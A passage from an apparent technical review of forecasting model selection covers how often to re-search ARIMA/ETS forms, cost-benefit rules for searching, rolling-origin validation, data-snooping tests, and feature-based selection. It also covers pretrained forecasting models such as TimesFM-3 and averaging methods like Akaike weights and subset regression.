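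This confirmation is useful because it comes mostly from different data. In the experiment by Petropoulos and colleagues, 48,000 of the 50,045 series came from the M4 competition. Those series make up only one of the 42 datasets here, and each dataset has equal weight in the average.

### How often to search again

When new observations arrive, a forecaster can re-estimate the current model's parameters or repeat the whole search for a model form (a set of ARIMA orders or ETS components). Many systems do both every time. *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models* (Spiliotis and Petropoulos, 2024) compared this with less frequent updating on large sets of monthly and daily series. Keeping the same form and re-estimating only some of the parameters gave similar or better accuracy than a full update, with much less computation.

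In *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, Katz (2026) ran a similar test on 47,982 monthly M4 series. The program made three-month forecasts in each of 36 successive months, using the latest 36 observations each time. It chose among up to 12 ETS forms by AICc and re-estimated the parameters every month, even when it kept the same form. The table gives MASE and computing time relative to searching again every month.

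| New search | Searches per series | Relative MASE | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 36 | 1.0000 | 1.000 |
| Every 4 months | 9 | 1.0000 | 0.282 |
| Every 6 months | 6 | 1.0004 | 0.199 |
| Every 8 months | 5 | 1.0006 | 0.167 |
| Every 12 months | 3 | 1.0022 | 0.114 |
| Never after the first | 1 | 1.0087 | 0.060 |

Keeping the first form for the whole three years raises the error by only 0.87%. Searching every eight months removes almost all of that increase and takes a sixth of the time that monthly searching does. Katz tested every interval from 2 to 12 months and found each one equivalent to monthly searching, within a preset margin of half a percent.

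Searching less often also makes forecasts more stable. When the program searched every eight months instead of every month, its forecasts for a given month changed about 6% less from one review to the next. Stability matters to a business that has already ordered stock based on an earlier forecast.

The model's form matters somewhat more at longer horizons. Among the 38,134 series long enough for 18-month forecasts, never repeating the search raised the error by 1.5% compared with repeating it every eight months.

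The same may be true of global models, which learn from many series at once. *Do global forecasting models require frequent retraining?* (2025) tests ten machine learning methods on two large retail datasets and finds that retraining less often can maintain accuracy with less computation.

### AICc is a poor warning signal

Instead of following a fixed schedule, a forecaster could search again when the current form appears to be failing. One possible signal is the form's AICc weight,

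w = exp(−Δ/2) / [sum of exp(−Δ_j/2) over all candidates],

where Δ is the form's AICc minus the lowest AICc on the list, and Δ_j is the same difference for candidate j. Katz uses −log w as a measure of the evidence against the current form. With two candidates and the current form 4 points behind, w is 0.12 and the measure is 2.1. If the two were tied, it would be 0.7.

Katz tested whether this measure predicts bad forecasts by simulating series that switch between two patterns of trend and seasonality. The program selected a form once, kept it, and recorded the measure and the error of the next three forecasts. Across four kinds of simulation with changing patterns, the rank correlation between the measure and the error averaged only 0.03 and was negative in two.

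Comparing forms on six recent, withheld observations worked better. The current form's excess error over the best alternative had an average correlation of 0.34 with later error. Part of this correlation may reflect how hard each series is to forecast, because the correlation was 0.41 in noisy simulations where the pattern never changed.

Katz's explanation is that 36 observations are too few for AICc weights to be reliable when every candidate is misspecified. The weights then often favor a form that overfits the recent data. A growing AICc gap is therefore weak evidence that the current model has started to forecast badly.

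On the real series, Katz added a held-out check every six months to the eight-month schedule and ran a new AICc search whenever the gap was large. This lowered the error at every horizon tested, but by only 0.14% at 18 months, and it raised computing time from 17% to 29% of what monthly searches take. Katz chose the threshold for a large gap using the same data, so the gain on new series could be smaller.

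### Comparing the gain with the cost

Another search is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. In a simplified form of Katz's rule, the forecaster should search again if

q × m × b > c,

where q is the probability that the current form is inadequate, m is the number of months the decision will affect, b is the monthly loss that a new search would avoid if the form is inadequate, and c is the full cost of searching and changing the model. That cost includes staff time and disruption as well as computing.

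Suppose forecast errors for a product cost a business $200 a month, and an inadequate form adds 5%, or $10. If there is a 20% chance that the form is inadequate and the next scheduled search is six months away, searching now would save an expected 0.2 × 6 × $10 = $12. An automatic search that costs a few cents is therefore worthwhile. If an analyst has to spend $30 worth of time checking the new model, the search is worthwhile only if the probability of an inadequate form exceeds $30/$60, or 50%.

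The rule can also help decide how often to search. Over 36 months, the errors for this product cost $7,200. If that cost is proportional to MASE, Katz's averages imply that searching every eight months saves about $58 compared with never searching again. That takes four extra searches, so each is worth about $15. Searching monthly instead saves only another $4 and takes 31 more searches, so each of those is worth about 14 cents. The computing for a search may well cost less than that, but reviewing and approving a new model every month would cost more.

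Searching a longer list of models makes sense if the extra accuracy is worth more than the extra computing. Petropoulos and colleagues assume that an hour on one processor core costs $0.05. At that price, raising the ARIMA limit from 3 to 4 costs about 0.005 cents per series and lowers MASE by about 0.2%. If losses are proportional to MASE, the higher limit is worthwhile whenever a forecast's errors cost more than about 2 cents. Raising the limit to 5 isn't worthwhile at any price, because it doesn't improve accuracy.

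Petropoulos and colleagues emphasize that K = 4 is only slightly more accurate than K = 3 but takes five times the computing. By this rule, the extra computing is still worth its cost for most products, though the total can be large for a business with a huge number of series. Assuming the same time per fit, each round of forecasts for a billion series would cost about $12,000 at K = 3, $59,000 at K = 4 and $3.5 million at K = 8.

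They consider a similar case with daily Walmart sales for 28,298 combinations of product and store. Many of these series contain zeros, which rules out multiplicative models and leaves six ETS forms on the full list and four on the reduced one. The reduced list took 31% less time, and its error, on a scaled measure based on squared errors, was 0.714, compared with 0.713 for the full list. For a billion series, they estimate that the reduced list would save $2,600 per round, or $135,200 a year with weekly forecasts. But the full list is the better choice if its 0.14% advantage is real and worth more than $2,600 per round to the retailer.

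### Where a wider search should pay more

Most of this evidence comes from monthly series forecast using only their own past values, and the two largest experiments used nearly the same M4 data. Very long series are a likely exception, because they contain enough data to estimate large models well. In *Distributed ARIMA Models for Ultra-long Time Series* (2020), allowing a wider range of orders improved the point forecasts and prediction intervals of ordinary ARIMA models, but took much more computing time.

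Frequent searches should also help more after a lasting change. In Katz's simulations, searching monthly was best when the level of a series shifted permanently by 30% or 80%. With occasional outliers, it was best to search only once or twice per series after the start, which gave errors 8% to 11% lower than monthly searching. When the disturbance lasted six months and then disappeared, never searching again was best, with an error about 6% lower. A forecaster who sees a sudden jump in sales often can't tell at first which of these cases it is.

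Trying a different kind of model may improve accuracy more than adding higher orders within the same family. On the 50,045 monthly series, the regression-tree model that Petropoulos and colleagues used as a benchmark had a MASE of 0.921, about 1% lower than that of the best ARIMA search. It took 7.7 seconds per series, including the search over its settings, less than half the time of the ARIMA search at K = 5. On the Walmart data, however, a similar tree-based method was slightly less accurate than ETS, with an error of 0.717.

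## Choosing by held-out forecasts or by experience with other series

A forecaster can choose a model by its past accuracy, either on the same series or on many others, instead of by AICc. A third option is to forecast every series with a single pretrained model, without selecting a model for each one.

### Testing models from a rolling origin

A rolling-origin test forecasts held-out observations from one date after another. For 60 months of sales and a three-month horizon, it could work like this:

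1. Fit every candidate to months 1 to 36 and forecast months 37 to 39.
2. Add month 37, fit again and forecast months 38 to 40.
3. Continue until the forecasts reach month 60, which takes 22 rounds in total.
4. Average each candidate's errors and choose the candidate with the lowest average.
5. Fit that model to all 60 months and forecast the future.

All the candidates forecast the same months in the same units, so the program doesn't need their likelihoods. It can compare ARIMA with ETS, models with different numbers of differences, and methods that have no likelihood at all. The test can also measure accuracy at the horizon that matters to the forecaster, whereas AIC measures fit one step ahead.

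The main drawback is the extra fitting. In the experiments by Petropoulos and colleagues, scoring every seasonal ARIMA model up to a total order of 4 took 4.3 seconds per series. Repeating those fits at 12 origins would take about 51 seconds, slightly more than a single AICc search up to order 6. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that ETS and ARIMA programs usually refit at every origin, while machine learning methods usually avoid much of this refitting by keeping their parameters and only taking in the new observations.

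The program also has to keep later data out of the earlier fits. If it smooths the whole series before separating the test months, for example, the training data will contain information about those months.

Short series are a bigger problem, because a few test months can't separate similar models. Suppose two models have equally large, normally distributed errors. Each model's errors are independent from month to month, but the two models' errors in the same month have a correlation of 0.95. After 12 one-month forecasts, the difference between their mean squared errors has a standard error equal to 18% of either model's mean squared error. Reducing that to 5% would take 156 test months. AIC uses every observation for both fitting and scoring, so it makes better use of a short series.

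For short series, Hewamalage and colleagues recommend ordinary cross-validation if the candidates are pure autoregressions. This method pairs each value with its lags, divides these rows randomly into, say, five groups, and predicts each group with a model fitted to the other four. It requires a stationary series and a model that leaves no autocorrelation in its errors. It doesn't work with the usual ETS software, which must process observations in order.

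### When held-out selection acts like AIC or BIC

Held-out tests can also select unnecessary parameters. Suppose a series is independent normal noise around zero, and the forecaster compares a forecast of zero with the average of the training data. The average wins if the mean of the test data happens to be closer to it than to zero. With r training observations and m test observations, the probability of this is

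1/2 − arctan(½√(m/r))/π.

The table assumes that the program estimates the average once, without refitting. The probabilities are the same for any length of series.

| Share of data held out | Chance of choosing the unnecessary average |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 6% |

When the true mean is zero, AIC still chooses an estimated mean over a forecast of zero about 16% of the time. Holding out a larger share of the series for testing makes this mistake less likely when choosing by held-out forecasts. The mean is then estimated from fewer observations and forecasts worse, and the longer test makes its disadvantage easier to detect. But a larger test share also excludes effects that are real but weak. If the true mean is c, the noise variance is σ², and the mean is estimated from r observations, the estimated mean has a lower expected squared error than a forecast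 of zero only when c² exceeds σ²/r.

Inoue and Kilian (2006), in *On the selection of forecasting models*, compared held-out selection with information criteria. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, summarize the large-sample theory. If the share of the data held out for testing approaches a constant between zero and one as the sample grows, held-out selection behaves like AIC and still has a positive probability of choosing a model that is too large. If the share approaches one, a 1992 result by Wei shows that held-out selection is consistent, like BIC.

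Shortening the estimation window has a similar effect. Inoue, Rossi and Jin prove in *Consistent Model Selection* that rolling-window tests can find the correct one of two nested models if the window grows at a suitable rate, more slowly than the series. This holds even when the parameters change over time. The test is not consistent if the window is a fixed fraction of the series, which is the more common choice.

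Held-out testing therefore does not automatically protect against change. In the working-paper version of *On the Selection of Forecasting Models*, Kilian and Inoue (2003) show that when the models do not account for a structural change, both information criteria and held-out tests may select a model that forecasts worse than the best candidate.

Costantini and Kunst simulated series of 50 and 100 observations and used either AIC or a rolling test on the second half to choose between an AR(1) and an ARMA(1,1). The rolling test gave better forecasts when the extra lagged error was useless or nearly so, especially with 50 observations. AIC did better when the lagged error had a strong effect, and it improved relative to the rolling test with 100 observations. Because AIC is also much faster, they slightly prefer it. But each method chose between only two models, so we can't tell from their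 results which would work better with a long list of models.

### What happens when the test period is reused

When a forecaster picks the best of many models by held-out score, the selection biases that score just as it biases AIC. Suppose 100 models are exactly as accurate as a benchmark, and the errors in their measured leads over it are independent. If the forecaster tests each lead separately at the 5% level, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will look significant.

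Trying one model, looking at its score and then adjusting it has the same effect, even if the forecaster never writes down a list of models. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, points out that reusing data this way is practically unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to study.

White's reality check tests whether the best candidate's lead over a benchmark is larger than luck would explain:

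1. For each test date, subtract each candidate's loss, such as its squared error, from the benchmark's loss. Average these differences to get each candidate's lead, and record the largest.
2. Draw blocks of test dates at random with replacement, using the same dates for every candidate.
3. Recalculate the leads on these dates, subtract each candidate's original lead, and record the largest result.
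4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of these results that are at least as large as the lead in step 1.

Resampling in blocks preserves the dependence between neighboring dates, and using the same dates for every candidate preserves the correlation between candidates. With 100 independent candidates, the best lead must exceed about 3.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.6 for one candidate chosen in advance. If the leads have a correlation of 0.9, the threshold is only about 2.4. The resampling accounts for this correlation, so there is no need to estimate an effective number of candidates.

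But the forecaster must include every model tried, since the test can't correct for any left out. *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* (Romano and Wolf, 2005) introduced a more powerful stepwise procedure that can identify several models that beat the benchmark.

The model confidence set doesn't need a benchmark. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) starts with all the candidates and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equality, the procedure removes the worst-performing model and tests the rest, repeating this until the test no longer rejects. At a 90% confidence level, the remaining set should contain the best model in at least 90% of large samples. A short or noisy test period may leave dozens of models in the set, which means the data can't identify a single best model. The one that needs the least computation may then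 be a sensible choice.

These procedures are better for judging a claimed improvement than for choosing the model to forecast with. In simulations by Costantini and Kunst, forecasts often got worse when the larger model had to pass a significance test as well as win the held-out comparison. A 5% test requires strong evidence, but a forecaster may do better with a model that is only probably superior. To estimate the chosen model's accuracy, the forecaster can set aside a final test period and use it only once, after choosing the model.

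### Learning which models suit which series

A single series may be too short for a reliable test, but a business or researcher may have thousands of others. Feature-based selection uses them to learn which forecasting methods suit which kinds of series. It describes each series by numerical features, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality and the correlation between neighboring values, and tests several methods on it. It then learns to predict from the features alone which methods will do well.

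FFORMS, short for feature-based forecast model selection, treats the choice of method as a classification problem. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns to predict the most accurate method for a series from the series' features. For a new series, the program calculates these features, uses the forest to choose a method and fits only that one. Nearly all the computation happens in advance.

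FFORMA, short for feature-based forecast model averaging, came second in the M4 competition. It predicts a weight for each of nine methods instead of choosing one. It trains decision trees to minimize the error of the weighted forecast, so misjudging which of two nearly equal methods is better adds little to that error. But FFORMA has to fit all nine methods to each new series, because they all receive some weight.

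### MetaARIMA

*MetaARIMA* (Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares, 2026) applies the same idea to the orders of an ARIMA model. Its pool allows p and q from 0 to 4 and d, P, D and Q of 0 or 1, which gives 400 seasonal models. The pool for yearly data has 50 models.

To train the system, they fitted the whole pool to each of 95,000 monthly, quarterly and yearly M4 series and tested the forecasts on held-out observations. That took about 30 million fits. For each series, they marked the most accurate quarter of the models, because the differences among the best few were often too small to identify one winner. They then compressed the 400 yes-or-no marks into 50 numbers, since similar models tend to succeed on the same series, and trained a set of regression trees to predict these numbers from 42 features.

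For a new series, MetaARIMA predicts a score for each model and selects 25 candidates. It adds them one at a time, each time choosing the model with the highest value of

0.75 × predicted score − 0.25 × highest correlation with a model already chosen,

where the correlation is between the two models' errors across the training series. For example, a model with a score of 0.58 and a correlation of 0.95 gets 0.20, while one with a score of 0.50 and a correlation of 0.40 gets 0.28. The second is preferred because it is less likely to fail on the same series as the models already on the list.

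The program then fits the 25 candidates to a short recent stretch of the series, four years for monthly data. It discards the half with the worst AICc, doubles the stretch and repeats until one model remains. MetaARIMA still uses AICc, but on a much shorter list. Some of these comparisons are questionable because the candidates can have different values of d and D.

Cerqueira and colleagues tested the system on series from three other collections. The table gives average MASE. AutoARIMA is a Python version of Hyndman and Khandakar's stepwise search.

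| Test series | MetaARIMA | AutoARIMA | AutoETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, monthly | 0.871 | 0.916 | 0.906 |
| M3, monthly | 0.714 | 0.737 | 0.723 |
| Tourism, monthly | 1.166 | 1.217 | 1.257 |
| M1, quarterly | 1.703 | 1.688 | 1.661 |
| M3, quarterly | 1.140 | 1.233 | 1.144 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 1.495 | 1.618 | 1.599 |
| M1, yearly | 3.820 | 3.791 | 3.957 |
| M3, yearly | 3.090 | 3.131 | 2.695 |
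| Tourism, yearly | 3.477 | 3.635 | 3.630 |

MetaARIMA beat AutoARIMA on seven of the nine sets, and its error was 3% to 5% lower on the monthly ones. Accuracy improved as the number of candidates rose to about 30, then gradually declined. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting during the final selection.

MetaARIMA's saving in computation is less certain. The MetaARIMA paper reports no running times, only the number of observations each method processes on the M3 monthly series. By that count, MetaARIMA needs 66% fewer than AutoARIMA. But AutoARIMA's total of 14.1 million is exactly 94 times the number of training observations, so the comparison assumes that every stepwise search fits 94 models, the software's default maximum. Many searches stop much earlier. If the average search stopped after 32 fits or fewer, AutoARIMA would process fewer observations than MetaARIMA.

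### One pretrained model for every series

A pretrained forecasting model, or time series foundation model, is a large neural network trained on many series. It can forecast a new series from its history without estimating any parameters for it, and the user doesn't need a list of candidate models.

Google released one such model, TimesFM-3, on August 31, 2026. It has 330 million parameters, and its training data contain more than a trillion time points. It processes a history in blocks of 32 observations and returns nine quantiles for each future date, using the median as its main forecast.

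Testing these models on public data is difficult because they may have been trained on it. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a review of 401 evaluation datasets in which only about 6% were absent from all the models' training collections. They therefore simulated new series from nine known processes, including autoregressions, seasonal series, a sudden shift in level, growth that levels off, and demand that is often zero. For each process, they generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), 7,200 in all, and forecast the next 12 steps.

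TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and AutoARIMA in 10. In direct comparisons, TimesFM-3 was significantly better than AutoARIMA in 11 combinations and significantly worse in 9.

AutoARIMA did best on seasonal data with enough history. On series from a seasonal ARIMA process with at least four yearly cycles, its error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. With only two cycles, AutoARIMA never selected a seasonal model, and TimesFM-3's error was 42% lower. Repeating last year's values was even more accurate, because it requires no estimation.

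TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate after a sudden change in level. Its apparent advantage on demand with many zeros was misleading, because forecasts near the median score well on MASE and the median of such a series is close to zero. Forecasting zero every time scored even better.

TimesFM-3's clearest advantage was that it never did very badly. For each method, the table gives the highest ratio of its average error to the best method's average error for the same process and length.

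| Method | Worst error relative to the best method |
|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 2.18 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.22 |
| TiRex | 2.24 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.75 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 3.06 |
| AutoETS | 3.50 |
| Seasonal naive | 5.65 |

This robustness doesn't extend to pretrained models in general, since TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and the two Chronos models are also pretrained and didn't show it. Without the two-cycle seasonal series, AutoARIMA's worst ratio falls to 1.62. TimesFM-3's advantage also disappeared at longer horizons. For one series that had leveled off near 200, its average forecast fell to 128 after 48 steps. The simulated series were new, but TimesFM-3 had trained partly on artificial data and may have learned from similar processes.

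### The price of selecting the orders

Ebrahim and colleagues also fitted ARIMA models with the true orders, so the program had to estimate only the parameters. Comparing these models with AutoARIMA shows how much error comes from selecting the orders. With 24 observations, selection raised AutoARIMA's error by 9.9% to 13.9% for an AR(1), an ARMA(1,1) and an ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift.

For nonseasonal data, AutoARIMA's limits allowed only 21 combinations of p and q for each value of d, and the stepwise search may not have fitted them all. The loss of accuracy also includes the effect of mistakes in choosing d, which AutoARIMA doesn't select by AICc, so a better penalty for p and q would not necessarily remove it.

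When given the true orders, ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 combinations generated by ARIMA processes. For the AR(1) with 24 observations, ARIMA's MASE was 1.351 and TimesFM-3's was 1.417, about 5% higher. Having to select the orders increased AutoARIMA's error by more than that. A forecaster with real data doesn't know the true orders, so a pretrained model, which doesn't need to select them, can forecast better than AutoARIMA even when the true model is among AutoARIMA's candidates.

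### Accuracy and cost on real series

TimesFM-3's developers report that it ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks. Ebrahim and colleagues compared it with other methods on 1,000 monthly M4 series, using the competition's official 18-month test period. They then repeated the test with only the last 24 months of history.

| Method | MASE, full history | MASE, last 24 months |
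|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | 0.889 | – |
| TiRex | 0.916 | 1.027 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.917 | 1.087 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.929 | 1.046 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.939 | 1.175 |
| AutoETS | 0.966 | 1.129 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 |

Although FFORMA dates from 2018, it had the lowest error with full histories, about 5% below AutoARIMA's. TimesFM-3 was only 1% better than AutoARIMA with full histories, but its advantage grew to 11% with 24 months of history. However, the sample contains mostly long series, and the pretrained models may have been trained on some of the M4 data.

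A test on more recent data avoids much of that problem. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. AutoARIMA had an average MASE of 0.540, compared with 0.556 for TiRex and 0.607 for TimesFM-3. The gap between AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant, partly because a few very poor forecasts raised TimesFM-3's average.

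The difference in computing time was much larger. On seasonal series of 96 observations, AutoARIMA took 2.37 seconds per series on one processor core and AutoETS took 0.11 seconds. TimesFM-3 took 0.025 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At those speeds, a million series would take 27 days with AutoARIMA and seven hours with TimesFM-3. Without a graphics card, TimesFM-3 took 0.047 seconds but used 12 processor threads, so it may have used several times as much total processor time as AutoETS.

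### Choosing among pretrained models

With a pretrained model, the forecaster no longer has to choose orders for each series but still has to choose the model. The best pretrained model in the simulations was not the best on the M4 series or the recent economic data. Businesses have fewer options because Google's standard license for the TimesFM-3 weights prohibits commercial use. The licenses for TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 permit it.

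AIC and BIC can't choose among pretrained models, because these models don't estimate any parameters from the series. Rolling-origin tests can, and they take little compute because there is nothing to refit. If five pretrained models all ran at TimesFM-3's speed on a graphics card, testing them at 12 origins would take about 1.5 seconds per series, less than one AutoARIMA search. The test dates must come after each model's training data ends, because otherwise that data may include the test values.

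A business can also choose one model for all its series, which makes the comparison much less noisy. In the earlier example, the difference between two models had a standard error of 18% over 12 months of forecasts. Averaging over 1,000 independent series would reduce it to 0.6%. Sales of related products often rise and fall together, so the real reduction would be smaller.

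## Averaging the candidates instead of choosing one

A forecaster who selects by AIC or BIC uses only the lowest-scoring model, even if the next one scores just a tenth of a point higher. The alternative is to average the forecasts of many candidates. The forecaster can give every candidate the same weight, calculate weights from the candidates' scores on one series, or learn weights from other series, as FFORMA does.

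### Near-ties and unstable choices

Long lists produce close scores because many candidates differ by only one minor term. In the earlier example with 20 useless, uncorrelated lags, adding or removing a lag changes AIC by the difference between 2 and that lag's improvement in fit. This difference is under 2 points for about 95% of useless lags, so on average 19 of the 20 models that differ from the winner by one lag score within 2 points of it. A few new observations can easily reorder them.

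Suppose model A forecasts 100, model B forecasts 110, and A's AIC is lower by 0.2. A small revision to the data then puts B ahead by 0.2. The selected forecast jumps from 100 to 110, while an average with the AIC weights described below moves only from 104.75 to 105.25.

Averaging can also reduce forecast error, because the models' errors partly cancel. If two forecasts each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average has an error variance of 0.9. With a correlation of 0.99, which is plausible for two autoregressions that differ by one lag, the variance falls only to 0.995. Averaging nearly identical models therefore makes the forecast more stable but only slightly more accurate.

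### Weights from AIC and BIC

Akaike weights use the same formula as the AICc weights described earlier, with AIC in place of AICc. Each candidate's weight is exp(−Δ/2) divided by the sum of exp(−Δ/2) over all candidates, where Δ is the candidate's AIC minus the lowest AIC. Halving the difference cancels the factor of 2 in AIC, so each weight is proportional to the maximized likelihood times e^−k. The table applies the formula to four models with made-up forecasts.

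| AIC difference | exp(−Δ/2) | Weight | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 47% | 100 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 29% | 104 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 17% | 110 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 6% | 90 |

The weighted forecast is 102.3. The best model gets less than half the weight, although most forecasters would select it. Disagreement between the models also widens the forecast interval. If each model's errors have a standard deviation of 5, the combined distribution has a standard deviation of about 7, because it includes the spread between the four forecasts.

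Using BIC in the same formula gives approximate posterior probabilities, like the 78% for AR(1) in the cod liver example. Averaging with these probabilities is called Bayesian model averaging. The AIC weights for that series are more even: 38% for AR(2), 35% for AR(1) and 18% for AR(3).

Both kinds of weight can give poor models most of the total when there are many of them. Suppose the candidates are one good model and 1,000 poor ones, each with an AIC or BIC 10 points higher. Each poor model gets only e^−5, or 0.0067, times the good model's weight, but together they get 6.7 times its weight, which leaves the good model with 13% of the total.

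A prior that accounts for the number of models can keep many poor models from together outweighing a good one. If the good model is the only one of its size and the poor ones all share another size, the EBIC prior with γ = 1 cuts the poor models' combined weight from 87% to 0.7%.

### Early tests on exponential smoothing

*Combined Forecasts Using the Akaike Weights* (Piłatowska, 2009) proposed a procedure for combining forecasts this way. *Combining exponential smoothing forecasts using Akaike weights* (Kolassa, 2011) tested weights from AIC, AICc and BIC on the M1 and M3 competition series. The weighted averages gave more accurate forecasts than the models the criteria selected, and their intervals had better coverage.

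Simpler combinations, such as medians and trimmed means, were sometimes worse than a single selected model. But neither they nor the weighted averages consistently outperformed the other.

Later results suggest that the weights are a weak point. Katz found that 36 observations were too few for reliable AICc weights, and FFORMA did well in the M4 competition with weights learned from forecast errors instead.

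### Occam's window and dynamic model averaging

With 30 optional predictors, a full Bayesian average includes about a billion models. Most have almost no weight individually, so Madigan and Raftery proposed in 1994 averaging only the models whose posterior probability is at least some fraction of the highest. They called this rule Occam's window and set the fraction at 1/20, which corresponds to a BIC difference of about 6. The window would exclude all 1,000 poor models in the example above.

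Dynamic model averaging lets the weights change over time. After each observation, it updates them by

new weight ∝ (old weight × predictive density)^α,

where the predictive density is the one that the model gave to the new observation in advance, and α is a forgetting factor slightly below 1. If two models have weights of 80% and 20%, and the second gave the observation four times the density, both have a weight of 50% in the next period. With α = 0.99 and quarterly data, a forecast from ten years ago counts about two-thirds as much as the latest one.

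The original method updates every model in every period. Onorante and Raftery (2014), in *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window*, avoid this by keeping a small, changing set of models:

1. Forecast with the current set and its weights.
2. Add every model that differs from a current one by a single predictor.
3. When the new observation arrives, calculate weights for the enlarged set.
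4. Drop the models outside Occam's window.

The program skips any model more than one predictor away from the current set. This assumes that the initial set is good and that the best models change slowly. Like a stepwise search, it can miss two predictors that are useful only together.

A newly added model has to be estimated from the start of the series, so the number of estimations grows with the square of the series length. For 25 predictors and 45 periods, updating every model takes 1.5 billion estimations. Evaluating 1,000 models per period takes about 1 million by Onorante and Raftery's formula, or 0.07% as many. Their paper gives 0.68%, the figure for 10,000 models.

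One study used model averaging to estimate euro-area GDP growth for the current quarter from about 30 candidate predictors, including past growth. From 2003 to early 2014, the mean absolute error was 0.33 percentage points, compared with 0.59 for an AR(2). Using only the highest-weighted model each quarter gave an error of 0.35. Most of the improvement over the AR(2) therefore came from adding predictors and changing the choice of model over time, and averaging contributed little.

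### Averaging random subsets

*Complete subset regressions* (Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann, 2013) proposes fitting every regression that uses exactly k of the K candidate predictors and averaging the forecasts with equal weights. The method doesn't score the models, and the forecaster chooses only k.

Averaging all the models that use k of the K predictors works by shrinking the coefficients. If the predictors are uncorrelated, each one has the same coefficient in every model that includes it and a coefficient of zero in the rest. Each predictor appears in k/K of the models, so its average coefficient is k/K times its coefficient in the full regression. When predictors are correlated, those in a model pick up part of the effect of those left out, and the shrinkage is no longer uniform.

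Elliott and colleagues forecast quarterly US stock returns from 1965 to 2010 with 12 predictors. The table shows the percentage reduction in mean squared error compared with forecasting the historical average.

| Predictors per model | Models averaged | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 66 | 4.1% |
| 3 | 220 | 3.9% |
| 6 | 924 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 66 | −9.0% |
| 12 | 1 | −16.9% |

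Bayesian model averaging reduced the error by at most 1.9% under 12 priors. Selection by AIC or BIC did worse than every subset average with up to ten predictors per model, so it must have raised the error by more than 9%. Stock returns are very hard to predict, which favors heavy shrinkage. The best number of predictors per model is known only in hindsight, but choosing it from past forecasts still gave lower errors than Bayesian averaging or the lasso.

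Shrinking helps most when many predictors each have a small effect. In the earlier example with 1,000 observations and 100 equally weak predictors, AIC raises the error variance by 16% and a regression on all 100 raises it by 10%. Averaging the forecasts from every subset of 80 predictors raises it by 8%. With five strong predictors and 95 useless ones, the best subset average raises it by about 8%, compared with 1.2% for BIC. Subset averaging treats all predictors alike, so it can't benefit when a few are much better than the rest.

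There are 5 × 10^20 ways to choose 80 predictors from 100, so the program draws subsets at random. Boot and Nibbering (2016), in *Forecasting Using Random Subspace Methods*, prove that the number of draws needed grows only slightly faster than the number of predictors. For 100 predictors, they estimate that about 460 draws are needed, and they use 1,000. The draws don't depend on the data, so the program doesn't search for good subsets, and it skips nearly all of them. Random subset regression outperformed competitors such as ridge regression and the lasso on at least 66% of 130 monthly US economic series.

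*High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand* (2025) applies the same shortcut to hospital admissions, averaging 1,000 of 100,100 possible regressions. *Random Subset Averaging* (2025) also varies the size of the subsets and replaces equal weights with weights estimated in two rounds. The first round combines models within a group of subsets, and the second combines the groups.

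### Averaging every context tree

For context trees, a program can calculate the full Bayesian average exactly. The search algorithm described earlier takes the larger of two values at each context, one for stopping there and one for splitting further. Kontoyiannis and colleagues show that adding the two values instead gives the evidence averaged over all trees:

A(s) = β P(s) + (1 − β) A(s, rise) A(s, fall).

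In the earlier example, a rise followed 8 of 10 rises and 2 of 10 falls. The tree with a split was about 16 times as probable as the tree without one, so their posterior probabilities are 94% and 6%. After a rise, the tree with a split gives another rise a probability of 77%, and the tree without one gives it 50%. The average, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is 76%.

With longer memories, the program gets the same kind of average by computing A for the series with a rise appended, then dividing it by A for the series alone. The average includes every tree, and computing it scales as well as searching for the best tree. Kernel grammars have no such recursion, so Saad and colleagues average a sample of expressions instead.

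### How widely the evidence spreads

In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) asked whether economic data favor models with only a few predictors. They used a prior in which each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise comes from a normal distribution centered on zero. The variance of that distribution controls how strongly the model shrinks the coefficients it includes. They estimated both q and the amount of shrinkage from the data, so the method can favor a small model, a large one with heavy shrinkage, or something in between.

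They applied it to six datasets, including monthly US industrial production with 130 predictors, annual US stock returns with 16, and state crime rates with 285. With 130 predictors, there are about 10^39 possible models. The program therefore takes a random walk that visits models in proportion to their posterior probability and skips nearly all of them.

Only the crime data clearly favored a small model. One variable, the square of income, appeared in 65% of the sampled models, and most others almost never did. In the other five datasets, the sampled models did not consistently leave out any predictor. For industrial production, the most likely share of useful predictors was 23%, or about 30 of the 130, but the data did not show which 30. Many different sets fit about equally well, partly because the predictors carry overlapping information.

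Giannone and colleagues then tested forecasts on data not used for fitting, with 45 successive one-year test periods for industrial production. The most probable models with up to five or ten predictors usually did worse than averages over many models. Small models selected by the lasso and similar methods also rarely beat the full average. Picking one model from such a list therefore discards useful information from the models that ranked almost as high.

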